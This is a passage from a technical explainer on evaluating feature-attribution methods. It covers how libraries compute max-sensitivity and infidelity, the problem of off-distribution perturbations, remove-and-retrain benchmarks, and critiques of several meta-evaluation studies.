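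Proving stability takes an upper bound. The curvature bound from the previous section, $L\,r$, is valid for the gradient, but $L$ is the largest curvature in the neighbourhood, which is just as hard to find. Yeh and colleagues also state a bound that needs only the network's weights. It applies to networks without biases built from softplus units, which are smooth versions of ReLUs, and has the form

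$$\text{SENS}_{\text{MAX}} \le \prod_{i=1}^{l} \frac{\|W_i\|^2}{4}\; r$$

where $W_i$ contains the weights of layer $i$. This bound fails for a network as small as two units in a row. If the first weight is 1 and the second is 0.1, the gradient near $x = 0$ changes at a rate of about 0.0136, while the formula allows 0.0025 at most, even if we divide by 4 only once. The bound can't be used to certify that an attribution is stable.

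### What the libraries divide by

Most evaluators use a software library instead of writing these algorithms themselves. The libraries use the name "max-sensitivity" for different quantities. Quantus, listed in the table, is a library for evaluating explanations.

| | Default draws | Default neighbours | Divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 50 | Up to 0.1 per feature | Each attribution's own length |
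| Captum | 10 | Uniform, up to 0.02 per feature | Length of the original attribution |
| Quantus | 200 | Gaussian noise, setting of 0.2 | Length of a vector not identified in the documentation |
| Attribench | None | Uniform, no default radius | Each attribution's largest absolute score |

The divisor has the greatest effect on what the number means. Suppose the input in the product example moves from $(2, 3)$ to $(2.1, 2.9)$. The gradient changes from $(3, 2)$ to $(2.9, 2.1)$, and the local form of integrated gradients changes from $(1.5, 1)$ to $(1.45, 1.05)$. The next table gives the resulting distances.

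| Divisor | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.141 | 0.071 |
| Length of the input | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Length of the original attribution | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| Each attribution's own length | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| Each attribution's largest absolute score | 0.057 | 0.057 |

Dividing by the norm of the input leaves the result dependent on the scale of the scores, as using no divisor does, while the other divisors remove this dependence. It also lowers the result for brighter pictures, because they have larger norms. The Quantus documentation names a function for the norm in the denominator but not the vector it applies to, so users need to check the code of their own version before they compare methods.

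The two methods tie in this example under each of the last three divisors, but these divisors can still give different values for how much an attribution has changed. In global form, both attributions always give the two features equal scores, and moving the input to $(2.1, 3.1)$ raises every score by 8.5%. Captum divides by the original length, which counts changes in the overall size of the scores as well as their pattern, so the result is 0.085. Yeh and colleagues scale each attribution to unit length, which leaves only changes in the pattern. Both attributions are then $(0.71, 0.71)$ before and after the move, so the distance is zero.

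Dividing by the largest score, as Attribench does, can greatly penalise spread-out maps. Suppose all 150,528 scores of a map have the same size and half of them change sign at a nearby input. The distance is 1.41 if we scale both maps to unit length, but 549 if we divide each by its largest score. For a map with a single nonzero score that moves to another pixel, both calculations give 1.41. Gevaert and colleagues describe another version that scales the maps to unit norm and takes the largest change in any single score instead of the straight-line distance.

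Attributions of all zeros need special treatment because their length is zero. Captum replaces that length with 1, so the gradient in the flat part of the levelled-off network gets a perfect score of 0. MindSpore, a machine-learning framework from Huawei, returns "not a number" instead. If an evaluator leaves out those results, the MindSpore average covers fewer images than the Captum average.

What a given radius means also depends on how the inputs are scaled. A radius of 0.1 is 10% of the range for pixel values between 0 and 1, but 5% for values between −1 and 1. Gevaert and colleagues standardise their images, so their radius of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation. Satkiewicz and colleagues used images with values between −1 and 1 and lowered the noise setting in Quantus from 0.2 to 0.02 to get what they considered a meaningful test of small changes.

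The noise distribution also affects the estimate. Quantus uses uniform noise for average sensitivity, but its documentation lists Gaussian noise as the default for max-sensitivity. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so some neighbours may lie outside the intended box, and the result is then no longer a lower bound on the maximum inside it. Quantus' *Getting Started* guide recommends varying the settings that tend to affect a metric. The guide's example for max-sensitivity uses ten draws instead of the default 200, which would lower the typical score in the brightness example from $1.7r$ to $1.1r$.

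### How the libraries compute infidelity

For infidelity, the main differences are the perturbations and whether the library applies optimal scaling.

| | Default draws | Perturbations | Optimal scaling | Model output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 1,000 | Noisy baseline or squares | Yes | Logits |
| Captum | 10 | Chosen by the user | Off by default | Chosen by the user |
| Quantus | 10 | Black squares, 4 by 4 pixels | No option for it | Logits by default |
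| Attribench | None | Chosen by the user | Always | Chosen by the user |
| InterpretDL | Fixed grid | Grey squares, 32 to 128 pixels wide | Always | Logits |

The entry on logits for Yeh and colleagues comes from a comment in InterpretDL about their published code. According to another comment, that code moves its squares one pixel at a time. InterpretDL moves them eight pixels at a time to save computation, so a 224 by 224 image needs 1,235 altered copies instead of the 72,579 that the same squares would need with one-pixel steps. A fixed grid gives the same answer every time, so there is no sampling error. But InterpretDL's largest square covers a third of the image, while Yeh and colleagues' largest on ImageNet covers less than 2%, so the two tests measure the effect of removing very different amounts of the image.

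Infidelity depends on whether the output is a logit or a probability. Suppose a two-class classifier gives a logit of 10 for "dog" and 0 for "cat". Covering one patch lowers the "dog" logit to 5, and covering another lowers it to 0. The second drop is twice as large as the first in logits, but about 75 times as large in probabilities (0.5 compared with less than 0.007). An attribution that predicts both logit drops perfectly has zero infidelity on logits. On probabilities, even after optimal scaling, its infidelity is 19% of that of an all-zero attribution.

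Probabilities are the natural choice if the user cares about the reported confidence, and they also reflect changes in the scores of competing classes. But the attribution method should then explain the probability too. Captum evaluates whatever function the user supplies, and the example on its *Metrics* reference page uses a classifier that returns probabilities. Attribench can compute infidelity for several output functions in one run, which shows whether the ranking of methods depends on the output function.

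Finally, the libraries assume different forms of scores. Attribench multiplies the scores by the input changes, which is correct for local-form attributions. InterpretDL multiplies them by masks of zeros and ones, which is correct for global-form ones. Neither calculation checks which form the user supplied, and optimal scaling can make a mistake hard to notice. If we multiply the gradient's global-form scores by the input changes in the product example, the infidelity is 252 without scaling, which looks suspicious. With scaling it is 4.42, close to the correct value of 4. Pairing the local-form scores with masks also gives 4.42.

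Captum supports both forms, but the user must specify which one applies. For global-form scores, its helper function computes the mask by dividing each input change by the distance from the baseline. A black pixel with a black baseline therefore gets a mask value of 0 even when it lies inside the removed square. This brings back the problem with black backgrounds that masks are meant to solve. Users can avoid it by supplying their own masks, with a 1 for every pixel in the square.

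## What happens when perturbed inputs are unlike the training data

Many of the altered inputs used to compute infidelity are unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph with a black square over the dog's head or a nearly black image from the noisy-baseline distribution. Training shapes a model's outputs only on inputs like the training examples, so its outputs on these altered inputs may be more or less arbitrary. The formula still uses the change in output as the correct answer, so an attribution that predicts that change gets a good score.

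Suppose that in the training data for the product example, the second feature is always 1.5 times the first. On this data, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ gives the same outputs as $h(x_1, x_2) = 1.5x_1^2$, a model that ignores the second feature, so testing on such data cannot distinguish them. But setting one feature to zero creates a pair of values that never occurs in the data, on which the two models can differ.

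| Removed | Drop in $f$ | Drop in $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 6 | 6 |
| $x_2$ | 6 | 0 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |

If the three removals are equally likely, the global-form attribution with the lowest infidelity is $(4, 4)$ for $f$ and $(6, 0)$ for $h$. Swapping them raises the infidelity from 4 to 12 for $f$ and from 0 to 8 for $h$. The ranking of the two attributions therefore depends entirely on the model's output for an input that would never occur in use.

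*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) demonstrates the effect with classifiers that differ only where data are scarce. All had a test accuracy of at least 99.5%, but their Shapley values differed drastically because these values depend on the outputs for unlikely combinations of features. Someone could change a model's outputs for such combinations to get a more acceptable explanation, while leaving its ordinary predictions unchanged.

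### Two views of the response

One reply is that even an odd response to a perturbed input is part of the model's behavior. $f$ uses its second feature and $h$ does not, so their attributions should differ.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between two ways of computing Shapley values should depend on the application. The interventional way replaces missing features without regard to the features that remain, which can create impossible combinations. The observational way uses values that typically accompany the remaining features, which avoids impossible combinations but can give credit to a feature the model never uses. In one of their examples, a linear model of mortality did not include body mass index, but the observational Shapley values still gave it some importance because it was correlated with features in the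 model.

"True to the Model or True to the Data?" recommends interventional Shapley values for explaining a decision to a rejected loan applicant. In its experiment, a logistic regression was trained on data from a lending site, and each applicant's features were then set to their averages one at a time, in the order of their Shapley values. Following the interventional order lowered the predicted odds of default much more than following the observational order. It had to, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is the amount the score drops when that feature is set to its average.

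The other case is a search for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. It used real measurements of 1,000 genes and a simulated response that depended on 40 of them. Here the observational values ranked more of the 40 near the top. The model could use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the others, which is fine for prediction but unhelpful to a biologist looking for causes.

The same distinction applies to infidelity. The model's response to altered inputs is the right standard when the question is how the model handles those inputs, such as whether a sticker on a road sign would change how a car reads it. But it is a poor standard for finding out what evidence the model uses in ordinary photographs. If we cover a dog's head with a black square, the drop in the model's score reflects both the missing head and the added square. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold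 Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) seeks a compromise with JBshap, a version of Shapley values that accounts for both the model and the data distribution.

### Fill-in values

Every removal has to put something in the gap, and each choice has its own way of going wrong.

| Fill | Information it can leak | Distortion it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Black or average colour | The outline of the gap | Sharp edges, and a colour that may itself be evidence |
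| Random values | The outline of the gap | Fine-grained noise that photographs lack |
| Blurred copy | Large shapes and colours | Loss of texture |
| Average of the surrounding pixels | Most of the content of a small gap | A smooth area where a large gap was |
| Generated content | The removed object, if its surroundings give it away | An object that was never there |

The information in a small gap is hard to remove because neighbouring pixels are so alike (on CIFAR-10, their correlation is 0.89). Filling the gap with generated content can restore even more of it. In the product example, a perfect generator would restore either feature from the other, so removing one feature would not change the output. If removing both still lowers the output by 6, the best attribution is $(2, 2)$ for both $f$ and $h$. The test no longer depends on off-distribution behaviour, but the attribution for $h$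 now gives credit to a feature that $h$ ignores.

A simpler precaution is to remove fewer pixels. Gevaert and colleagues stop their deletion test once 15% of the pixels are gone, because each step moves the image further from the training data. Stopping early limits this shift but leaves most of the pixel ranking untested.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed training on the altered images. Their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), computes an attribution for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the result. If the new network's accuracy is low, the attribution found the pixels that mattered.

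An experiment on ImageNet photographs shows why retraining makes a difference. When 90% of the pixels were removed at random, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53%. The images therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network could not use it.

ROAR takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained 1,350 networks to test 18 methods on three datasets at five levels of removal, with five training runs each. The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages squared scores over noisy copies of the input, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the scores over such copies, did much better. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single unsmoothed attribution.

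Gevaert and colleagues object that ROAR measures the accuracy of a different model from the one the attribution explains. The attribution $(6, 0)$ describes $h$ perfectly, but if we delete $x_1$ from the data and retrain, the new model can predict just as well from $x_2$. Accuracy then does not fall, so the attribution looks worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining changes the model and that features can be redundant. They answer that when accuracy does fall, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too, and that testing several levels of removal should reveal redundancy.

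Hooker and colleagues' own test on artificial data illustrates the objection. Of its 16 features, four carried a signal about the label, and all 16 carried the same random disturbance in different strengths. They removed the 12 features without a signal first, which they regard as the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy held up until all 12 were gone, which they count as a success for ROAR. But the best linear model gives weight to those 12 features because they help it estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the other four, so removing them does damage the original model. The retrained model recovers because it can cancel the disturbance using the remaining four. ROAR correctly identified which features carried information about the label, but the test without retraining gave a more accurate picture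 of the original model.

### Masks that give the answer away

A retrained network can also learn from the shape of the gaps. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a task of classifying whether an object is on the left or right of an image. Removing the pixels that a good attribution ranks highest removes the object, but the retrained network then infers the side from the position of the hole. Its accuracy stays high, so the attribution scores badly.

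They express this in terms of mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask of removed pixels and $x'$ the filled image, then

$$I(x'; C) = I(x'; C \mid M) + I(M; C) - I(M; C \mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information about the class in the mask alone. The third is the information the mask would add to the filled image. If the gaps are plainly visible, the third term is zero, so it doesn't offset the second.

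The leak is large in practice. On CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, without any pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full pictures.

ROAD (remove and debias) makes the gaps left by removed pixels hard to detect. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four that share a side with it and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. If some neighbours are also missing, it solves for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot recognise the filled pixels by their exact averages.

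Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by removing the most important pixels first, then by removing the least important first. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.01 when the removed pixels were filled with the average colour, and 0.61 with the new fill. The new fill also made retraining almost unnecessary, because it raised the correlation between rankings with and without retraining from 0.15 to 0.84 for one removal order and from 0.09 to 0.94 for the other. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

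The new fill also changed how the methods ranked. Among four versions of integrated gradients, the one with SmoothGrad had ranked last when the most important pixels were removed first. With the new fill, it ranked first in both removal orders. Hooker and colleagues' poor result for SmoothGrad may therefore be partly due to the fill they used.

Consistent rankings can still share a bias. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing half of each picture in a bird dataset, neither of which used the model. After ROAR's retraining, accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered random pixels and 28% when they removed one random rectangle. Removing a solid area destroys more information than removing scattered pixels, so a map whose high scores form solid areas has an advantage in ROAR whether or not it describes the model.

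They then blurred existing attribution maps. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model, but it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD score in 78, though some of the differences were small. Some of these improvements may be real, since a blurred map may describe the model better than a noisy one, just as a smoothed attribution can have lower infidelity. Still, because blurring alone can improve the scores, a better score on either benchmark is weak evidence that a method reveals more about the model.

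### Fine-tuning on masked inputs

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the model only once, on inputs with random parts removed, up to a fraction $\beta$ of the whole. Because the masks are random and don't depend on any attribution, they contain no information about the class, and the same copy can be used to evaluate every attribution method.

The evaluation then stays within what the copy has seen. To test the $s$ highest-scoring features, they remove a random share of them instead of all of them. For an input with $d$ features and an intended share $\alpha$, the actual share is

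$$\min\left(\alpha,\; \frac{\beta d}{s}\right)$$

so they never remove more than $\beta d$ features. The score is the average loss of accuracy.

To check the metric, the researchers took a good attribution and replaced growing proportions of it with noise, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. The table shows how well each metric recovered this ranking when they removed important features from images. We reversed the signs so that 1 means a perfect match and −1 means the exact reverse order. "Fidelity" removes all the top features and tests the unmodified model, while "R-Fidelity" removes a random share of them without fine-tuning the model.

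| Images and starting attribution | Fidelity | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ROAR almost always ranked noisier maps higher. F-Fidelity was best or tied for best in all four rows, but R-Fidelity matched it in three, so much of the benefit comes from removing less at a time. When Zheng and colleagues kept the important features and removed the others, all four metrics recovered the ranking perfectly, which suggests that the off-distribution problem depends on what the evaluator removes as well as how much.

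### What carries over to infidelity

ROAR does not carry over, because the retrained network is no longer the model that the attribution explains.

ROAD's fill can be used to compute infidelity, because the definition allows any perturbation. The evaluator draws a region, fills it from its surroundings, and sets $I$ to the original image minus the filled one. Global-form scores can be on the wrong scale for this test if they were computed with a different fill. For example, integrated gradients with a black baseline divides up the difference between the model's outputs for the original image and a black one, so it will usually overstate the effect of a fill that changes the image less. The attribution and the test should use the same fill, or the evaluator should at least apply optimal scaling.

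Two parts of F-Fidelity also work with infidelity. A cap on how much of the input is removed is a choice of perturbation distribution, and Yeh and colleagues' small squares on ImageNet already come close to one. An evaluator can also fine-tune the model on the perturbations that the test will use, but must then compute the attributions on the fine-tuned model. Otherwise, infidelity would compare one model's explanation with another's behaviour.

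That leaves the original model unexplained, unless the fine-tuned one replaces it. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) takes this approach with RoBERTa, a language model originally trained to guess masked words. Fine-tuning it for each task on partly masked text did not reduce its performance on any of 16 datasets, and a statistical test confirmed that masked text was no longer off-distribution. The developer can deploy this model and test explanations of it directly.

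### Text and documents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. You can't add 0.1 to a token, so the small input changes used in max-sensitivity can't be applied directly to text. An evaluator can add noise to the embedding (the vector that represents a token inside the model), but the result usually doesn't correspond to any word. Swapping a word for a synonym keeps the text natural, but even one swap can change the meaning.

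The usual perturbation for infidelity is to replace tokens with a mask or padding token, or to delete them. Deletion can turn "not good" into "good", which is an ordinary input with the opposite meaning. The resulting drop in the model's output is informative, but a single score for "not" can hardly describe its effect in every context.

Computing infidelity for a large language model requires choosing what counts as a feature and what counts as the prediction. Sarpong and Commey point out that the features could be sentences, parts of words, retrieved documents or the system prompt, and that the prediction could be the score of the next token, or the probability or correctness of a whole answer. Larger features have an advantage because a prompt is still normal after losing one of its retrieved documents, but not after losing half of a word.

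Scanned documents combine text, page layout and an image, and each of the three needs its own fill. To choose the fills, *DocXEval* replaced between 10% and 80% of the words and image patches at random, tried every combination of fills, and kept those that reduced the model's performance least. For LayoutLMv3, which takes all three as input, these were the mask token for text, a vector of zeros for a token's position and the average image for the picture. The paper argues that all fills remove information, so any extra loss in performance probably comes from off-distribution inputs. But a fill that leaks information also reduces performance less, and this method doesn't distinguish such a fill from one that keeps inputs closer to the training data.

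To measure infidelity, the same researchers added noise directly to each kind of input. Eleven of the 13 attribution methods got nearly identical scores, and the researchers concluded that this version of infidelity is unsuitable for documents. The noise changes every word and pixel at once, which may move the input so far from the training data that no attribution predicts much of the model's response. Comparing these scores with the score of an all-zero attribution would help test this explanation.

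### Tables

Columns in a table often depend on one another. If a test changes a loan applicant's age to 20 but leaves a credit history of 30 years, it measures the model's response to a person who can't exist. Changing related columns together, or copying their values from another real applicant, avoids some of these cases.

Categorical features cause a different problem, because perturbing them can produce values that match no category. Models often receive a category as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so "renter" might be $(1, 0, 0)$ and "owner" $(0, 1, 0)$. Setting the 1 to zero leaves the applicant with no housing status, and adding small noise turns $(1, 0, 0)$ into something like $(1.02, 0.01, -0.01)$. An evaluator can instead replace the whole vector with that of another category, but this is rarely a small change.

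*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* describes datasets in which 37% of the features were categorical on average. The study measured average and max-sensitivity with 20 perturbed copies of each row, using changes between 0.01 and 0.05. Changes of this size suit a normalised income but not a category. For one faithfulness metric, the researchers also had to reshape each row so that the software library, which was built with images in mind, would accept it as an image.

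### Time series

In a recording such as a heartbeat, the order of the values matters. Setting one value to zero in the middle of a smooth curve creates a spike, which a classifier may misclassify as a symptom. Interpolating between the neighbours removes the spike but restores most of the original value. Shuffling a stretch of the recording keeps its values but destroys their order. Replacing a whole window is most like removing a square from an image, and both require choosing replacement values.

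This matters more on some datasets than on others. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on recordings of human movement from 17 sensors, Fidelity, ROAR, R-Fidelity and F-Fidelity all recovered the correct overall ranking of the attributions. When the researchers kept only the important time steps in data about boiler faults, the correlation with the correct ranking was 0.22 for Fidelity, 0.36 for ROAR, 0.53 for R-Fidelity and 0.86 for F-Fidelity.

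Mercier, Dengel and Ahmed (2022) computed infidelity and sensitivity for six attribution methods on 17 time-series datasets in *TimeREISE*. Average sensitivity differed clearly between methods, ranging from 0.053 to 0.218. Average infidelity ranged only from 4.684 to 4.695, and they found no significant difference between the methods. But two datasets, with infidelities of about 52 and 18, account for almost 90% of that average. On a synthetic dataset of anomalies, integrated gradients scored 0.016 and feature ablation, a form of occlusion, scored 0.023. Dividing each infidelity by that of the all-zero attribution on the same dataset would have kept the two datasets with large output changes from hiding differences like this one.

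## Whether the two measures recognise good and bad attributions

We can test a measure by applying it to attributions whose quality we already know. Researchers have tried this with human participants, networks with random weights, decision trees and pure noise. In several of these tests, the assumed quality of the attributions is open to question.

### People guessing what a model used

Yeh and colleagues made pictures with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained two models to tell the two classes apart. In the first model's training data, the image always matched the caption. In the second model's data, they swapped the image for a random one 60% of the time, so only the caption was reliable. Both models had a test accuracy above 0.95. The first model's accuracy was 0.9 with only the image and 0.5, no better than chance, with only the caption. The second model's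 accuracy was 0.5 with only the image and 0.98 with only the caption. So it was known that the first model relied on the image and the second on the caption.

Sixteen people then looked at pictures in which the image and caption matched. They saw the model's prediction and one attribution, and had to work out which half the model had used. Each person did this for both models with four attributions, giving 128 answers, or 32 for each attribution. The fourth attribution was the one that minimises infidelity when the perturbations are the left and right halves of the picture.

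| Attribution | Infidelity | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Optimal for the two halves | 0.00 | 0.88 |

This design is better than asking people whether an explanation is convincing, because it compares their answers with a known fact about the model. Yeh and colleagues conclude that infidelity generally agrees with human evaluation, since people did better with attributions of lower infidelity. But the shares correspond to 15, 16, 17 and 28 correct answers out of 32, and guessing would give 16 on average, give or take about 3. The first three attributions therefore did not measurably help people, although the gradient's infidelity was more than 50% higher than integrated gradients', so all the evidence that lower infidelity helps people comes from the fourth attribution.

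That attribution had a large advantage, because its perturbations removed the same two halves of the image that people had to choose between. Its infidelity is zero if the scores in each half add up to the drop in output when that half is removed. Many attributions meet this condition for both halves. If Yeh and colleagues used masks and a pseudo-inverse, as they did for other image attributions, the result spreads each half's total evenly over its pixels. The map then has only two shades, and a viewer only has to pick the stronger one.

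The other maps show detail within each half and often highlight both halves, so viewers have to add up the scores by eye. People might have done much better with integrated gradients if they had seen only its total for each half. A fairer test would compute infidelity with perturbations that do not match the question, such as small squares, and check whether the attribution with the lowest infidelity still helped people most.

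### Networks with random weights

Yeh and colleagues also ran a version of Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test. They randomised the weights in the final layer of a ResNet-50, then computed the rank correlation between the attributions before and after. A low correlation means the attribution responded to the change.

| Attribution | Correlation of scores | Correlation of absolute scores |
|---|---|---|
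| Gradient | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Gradient, smoothed | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients, smoothed | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Square | 0.13 | 0.28 |

All five attributions pass if we keep the signs of the scores. Without the signs, only Square changes a lot. Yeh and colleagues take this as evidence that an attribution with low infidelity is faithful to the model.

Square's attributions have to change when the model's outputs change, because they are calculated from those outputs. But part of Square's lead may come from how the gradient-based attributions treat brightness. In global form, they multiply each slope by the pixel's value, so bright pixels tend to get large absolute scores whatever the network has learned. Yeh and colleagues notice that these maps highlight bright objects when the network is random. Square uses masks and does not multiply by pixel values.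 Comparing it with the gradient in local form would show how much of the difference comes from brightness.

This check also tests the attributions rather than the metric. To test infidelity itself, we could compute an attribution from the randomised network and score it on the original network, where its infidelity should be high. Infidelity passed a similar test in the previous section, where swapping the optimal attributions of $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ and $h(x_1, x_2) = 1.5x_1^2$ raised infidelity for both models. Yeh and colleagues do not report such a test for real networks.

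Their results for guided backpropagation are the closest substitute. Adebayo and colleagues found that this method's maps hardly changed when they randomised the network's weights, so we might expect it to have high infidelity. On ImageNet, however, its infidelity was lower than the gradient's (0.15 against 0.25), and the global forms of the two methods had equal infidelity on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

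Guided backpropagation's low infidelity on ImageNet may be deserved. Covering part of the main object probably lowers the output more than covering plain background, so a map of outlines can help predict which squares will lower it most. Optimal scaling then uses the model's outputs to set the overall size of the attributions. The resulting predictions can be fairly good for the trained network, even if the map would look the same for an untrained one.

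In the product example, a method could return the global-form scores $(4, 4)$ for every model. Under the three equally likely removals, it would have the lowest possible infidelity for $f$, even though its scores don't depend on $f$. On $h$, its infidelity would be 8, while the best attribution has 0. We can therefore catch such a method by testing it on several models, but not on $f$ alone.

An evaluator could also compute the infidelity of an edge detector's output on photographs. If an attribution method has no lower infidelity than the edge detector, the method's low infidelity is not evidence that it reveals what the network has learned.

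### Decision trees

A decision tree makes a prediction by comparing one feature at a time with a threshold, so we can follow its reasoning exactly. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, used trees to test four metrics. They trained the trees on synthetic images of 128 by 128 pixels containing circles, squares and crosses. The value to predict depended on the number of each shape:

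$$\frac{1}{2}\sin\left(\frac{\pi}{2}n_{\text{circles}}\right) + \frac{1}{4}\sin\left(\frac{\pi}{2}n_{\text{squares}}\right) + \frac{1}{6}\sin\left(\frac{\pi}{2}n_{\text{crosses}}\right)$$

To explain a prediction, they scored every pixel that the tree had checked to reach it. They based the scores on impurity, a measure of how mixed the training labels are at each point in the tree. They regarded these attributions as perfectly faithful and expected every metric to give them a perfect score. The table shows the averages over 2,000 test images.

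| Metric | Black backgrounds | Textured backgrounds | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.79 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 0.78 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Region perturbation | 0.22 | 0.23 | 1 |
| Infidelity | 5.99 | 86 million | 0 |

The faithfulness estimate is a correlation computed by removing one region at a time, and region perturbation is the AOPC of Samek and colleagues. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of the metrics is reliable enough for real use. They attribute the worse results on textured backgrounds to out-of-distribution inputs, since a black patch stands out on a texture but not on a black background.

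For infidelity, however, zero was the wrong value to expect, because impurity scores don't measure changes in output. Suppose a tree predicts 6 if $x_1$ is above 1 and 0 otherwise. For a tree that predicts numbers, impurity is usually the variance of the labels. If half the training examples have the label 6 and half have 0, the variance is 9 before the split and 0 after it, so $x_1$ gets a score of 9. If only a tenth have the label 6, the score is 3.24. In both cases, setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output from 6 to 0. Both scores correctly identify the feature the tree used, but neither predicts the drop of 6.

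Even scores in the right units can have an infidelity above zero. Suppose another tree predicts 6 if both $x_1$ and $x_2$ are above 1, and 0 otherwise. At the input $(2, 3)$, removing either feature or both lowers the output by 6, as in the product example. The lowest possible infidelity under the three removals is therefore 4, even though we know exactly how the tree works.

The reported values also cast doubt on the off-distribution explanation. A regression tree normally predicts an average of training labels, which here all lie between $-11/12$ and $11/12$. Its output therefore can't change by more than about 1.83, however strange the altered image is, and an all-zero attribution would have an infidelity of at most 3.4. An infidelity of 86 million means that the attribution typically predicted drops of about 9,000, an error too large to be explained by erratic outputs from the tree.

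The more likely cause is a mismatch of units. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used Quantus, which has no option for optimal scaling. Blackening a patch of black background doesn't change the input, so the predicted drop is zero, but blackening a patch of texture can change each pixel by up to 255 if the pixel values have not been rescaled, and the predicted drop grows in proportion. The attributions' bad infidelity scores were therefore correct, because they predicted the output so poorly.

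The number itself may also be wrong. Infidelity on the textured images was as low as 3.09 and as high as 48 billion. With that range and an average of 86 million, the standard deviation could be at most about 2 billion, but the paper lists 11 billion.

### Random noise that counts as stable

In *Meta-evaluating stability measures*, the same three researchers tested max-sensitivity and average sensitivity. They first trained a tree on images with textured backgrounds and computed its attributions as before. Both measures were 0.000, which they count as a pass because they expected a perfect explanation to be perfectly stable.

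But a correct explanation of a tree can be unstable. When a pixel value crosses a threshold, the tree takes a different branch and may check different pixels from then on. This tree had 64,337 nodes and a maximum depth of 3,064, so it had many thresholds. A sensitivity of zero is not necessarily correct, then, and a constant attribution would also have passed the test.

For the second test, they replaced the attributions with Gaussian noise and the predictions with random numbers between 0 and 1. They expected a value of 1.0, meaning complete instability, but max-sensitivity was 0.011 and average sensitivity was 0.010, so random noise scored as almost perfectly stable on both measures.

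The researchers say the instability is hidden because the measures consider only neighbours whose predictions differ by less than the radius. But in both Yeh and colleagues' definition and the formula the researchers print, the radius limits how far the input moves. Captum and Quantus also choose neighbours by changing the input. Quantus can discard results when the prediction changes, but does not do so by default.

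Selecting neighbours by their predictions would not have produced such low values anyway. The noise does not depend on the predictions, so two noise maps differ just as much when the predictions are similar.

A short calculation suggests that the problem was scaling. A 128 by 128 image has 16,384 pixels. If we draw a separate noise map for each of two inputs, with a standard deviation of 1 per pixel, the distance between the maps is about $\sqrt{2 \times 16{,}384} \approx 181$. If we first scale both maps to unit length, as Yeh and colleagues do, the distance is about 1.41. Both distances are far larger than 0.011, so the calculation that produced 0.011 must either have divided by something large or reused much of the same noise.

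The paper does not describe any scaling, but the software may have divided the distances by the length of the input image. For a greyscale image with typical pixel values around 128, that length is about 16,384, and $181 / 16{,}384$ is 0.011. This would also explain why the reported standard deviation was 0.003, more than a quarter of the average, because the lengths of images vary with their brightness, whereas distances between noise maps of this size vary by less than 1%.

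The same divisor would undermine the first test as well. The tree's impurity scores are probably small, because its labels lie between 0 and 1. Dividing by about 16,000 could make even a complete change in the attribution round to 0.000.

The random-output test still provides a useful reference value. When attributions are scaled to unit length, a method that returns fresh noise for every input has a max-sensitivity of about 1.41. Square's max-sensitivity on ImageNet was 1.33, so at the sampled neighbour where its map changed most, the map was, on average, almost as different from the original as an unrelated random map would be. Comparing a method with this reference value can reveal only noise that changes from one input to the next.

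### Testing metrics without correct answers

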